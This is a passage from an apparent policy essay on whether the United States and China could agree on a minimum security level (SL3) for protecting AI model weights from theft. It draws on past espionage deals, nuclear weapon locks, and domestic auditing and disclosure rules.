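The other side's spies might well be the first to notice such neglect. Suppose an American agency finds a Chinese lab so poorly protected that a gang could rob it. If the agency warns Beijing, it reveals that it has been inside and loses its access. An agency judged on the intelligence it collects has good reason to keep quiet and go on collecting, but a terrorist group might find the same opening. The two governments could agree in advance to send such warnings through the incident channel and not to ask how the sender knew. That would help only if political leaders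 rather than the agencies decided when to send a warning.

The United States and China have tried to limit espionage by agreement before. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own firms, but they didn't restrict spying for national security. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups did fall, but that the decline had started about a year before the deal. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. Whether a theft broke the deal depended on the hacker's motive, which the victim usually can't see. If a state stole a model's weights today, it could use them for weapons research and also pass them to a private company. A floor at SL3 avoids the question of motive because it regulates only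 what each country's own labs do.

### Helping a rival lock its weapons

The United States has helped other nuclear powers protect their weapons from thieves while limiting what it told them. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, though the designs stayed secret. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. A Soviet lock would make a stolen bomb less useful to the thief without helping the Soviet Union in a war.

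The United States set different limits on the nuclear help it gave each country. In the 1970s it helped France's nuclear weapons programme through what officials called "negative guidance", as Richard Ullman revealed in *The Covert French Connection* (1989). French scientists described what they were doing, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. When China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American weapon design. After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million on helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007. It supplied equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles but withheld the locks. Pakistani officials also worried that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable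 their weapons.

SL3 is easier to share than a nuclear lock because its main standards are already public. The two governments could compare how they apply those standards without giving up much. Negative guidance would be riskier, because if an NSA expert told a Chinese lab that its plan was not good enough, the lab would learn that the NSA might know a way in. After the Pakistani experience, no one should expect a Chinese lab to install security software from an American agency, or an American lab to install it from a Chinese agency.

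The comparison also makes the proposal look better than it is, because a lock on a Soviet warhead did not hinder American spies, whereas a good limit on copying weights hinders everyone, including spies. Technical exchanges are also a source of intelligence. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue AI safety talks show Washington Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably learn as much about American labs.

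The United States and China have also worked together directly on nuclear security. In 2016 they opened a centre in Beijing to train people in protecting nuclear material, and the United States helped to equip it. Both countries have invited teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency to review their protection of civilian nuclear sites. These visits are voluntary, and the host chooses the site and receives the report in confidence. The United States showed its visitors a research reactor in 2013, well away from any weapons. An AI lab could similarly show foreign experts a copy of its security arrangements, built around an old model whose weights no longer mattered.

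Such a visit could show that a lab knows how to meet SL3, but not that it does so everywhere. Michael O'Hanlon similarly points out in the Brookings collection that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier, and that negotiators have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Domestic rules may get there first

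The White House is already working on its own standards. It said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards put into practice voluntary commitments from September. The internal controls could include protection against theft, but they could also be mostly rules for supervising AI systems.

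If the standards require SL3 or more, an agreement with China would add no new requirements for these companies. The United States would also have auditors whose certificates it could show to Beijing. It would have lost the chance to trade its labs' security for something in return, but that matters little if each side is acting for its own reasons. If the standards are below SL3, the companies could fairly ask why they should have to do more under a deal with China than their own government requires. The Miami summit is about six weeks before the deadline, so anything the leaders agree to there would have to leave room for standards that don't yet exist.

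Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they keep insiders and outsiders from taking unreleased model weights. This lets the public compare companies' promises. But the rules set no minimum level of security, so a developer with modest defences can comply by describing them accurately.

China has a grading system that could be used to set a security floor. Its cybersecurity law requires operators to assign their computer systems to one of five protection levels, and an outside body must assess level 3 systems every year. China's level 3 isn't equivalent to RAND's SL3, because the Chinese levels depend on how much harm would follow if a system failed, while RAND's depend on how strong an attacker the defences can stop. A bank's payment system could be at China's level 3 without ever undergoing anything like an OC3 test. The two governments would need to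 work out which Chinese requirements correspond to which American ones, a narrow technical task of the kind MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to cover.

Domestic rules will probably move faster than diplomacy, since each government can change its own without the other's consent. If labs in both countries end up above SL3, the agreement would matter mainly as a standard for other countries to adopt. Zheng warns that malicious groups will look for the least regulated systems, and a terrorist group that could not steal from a lab in California or Beijing might try one in a country outside the agreement.
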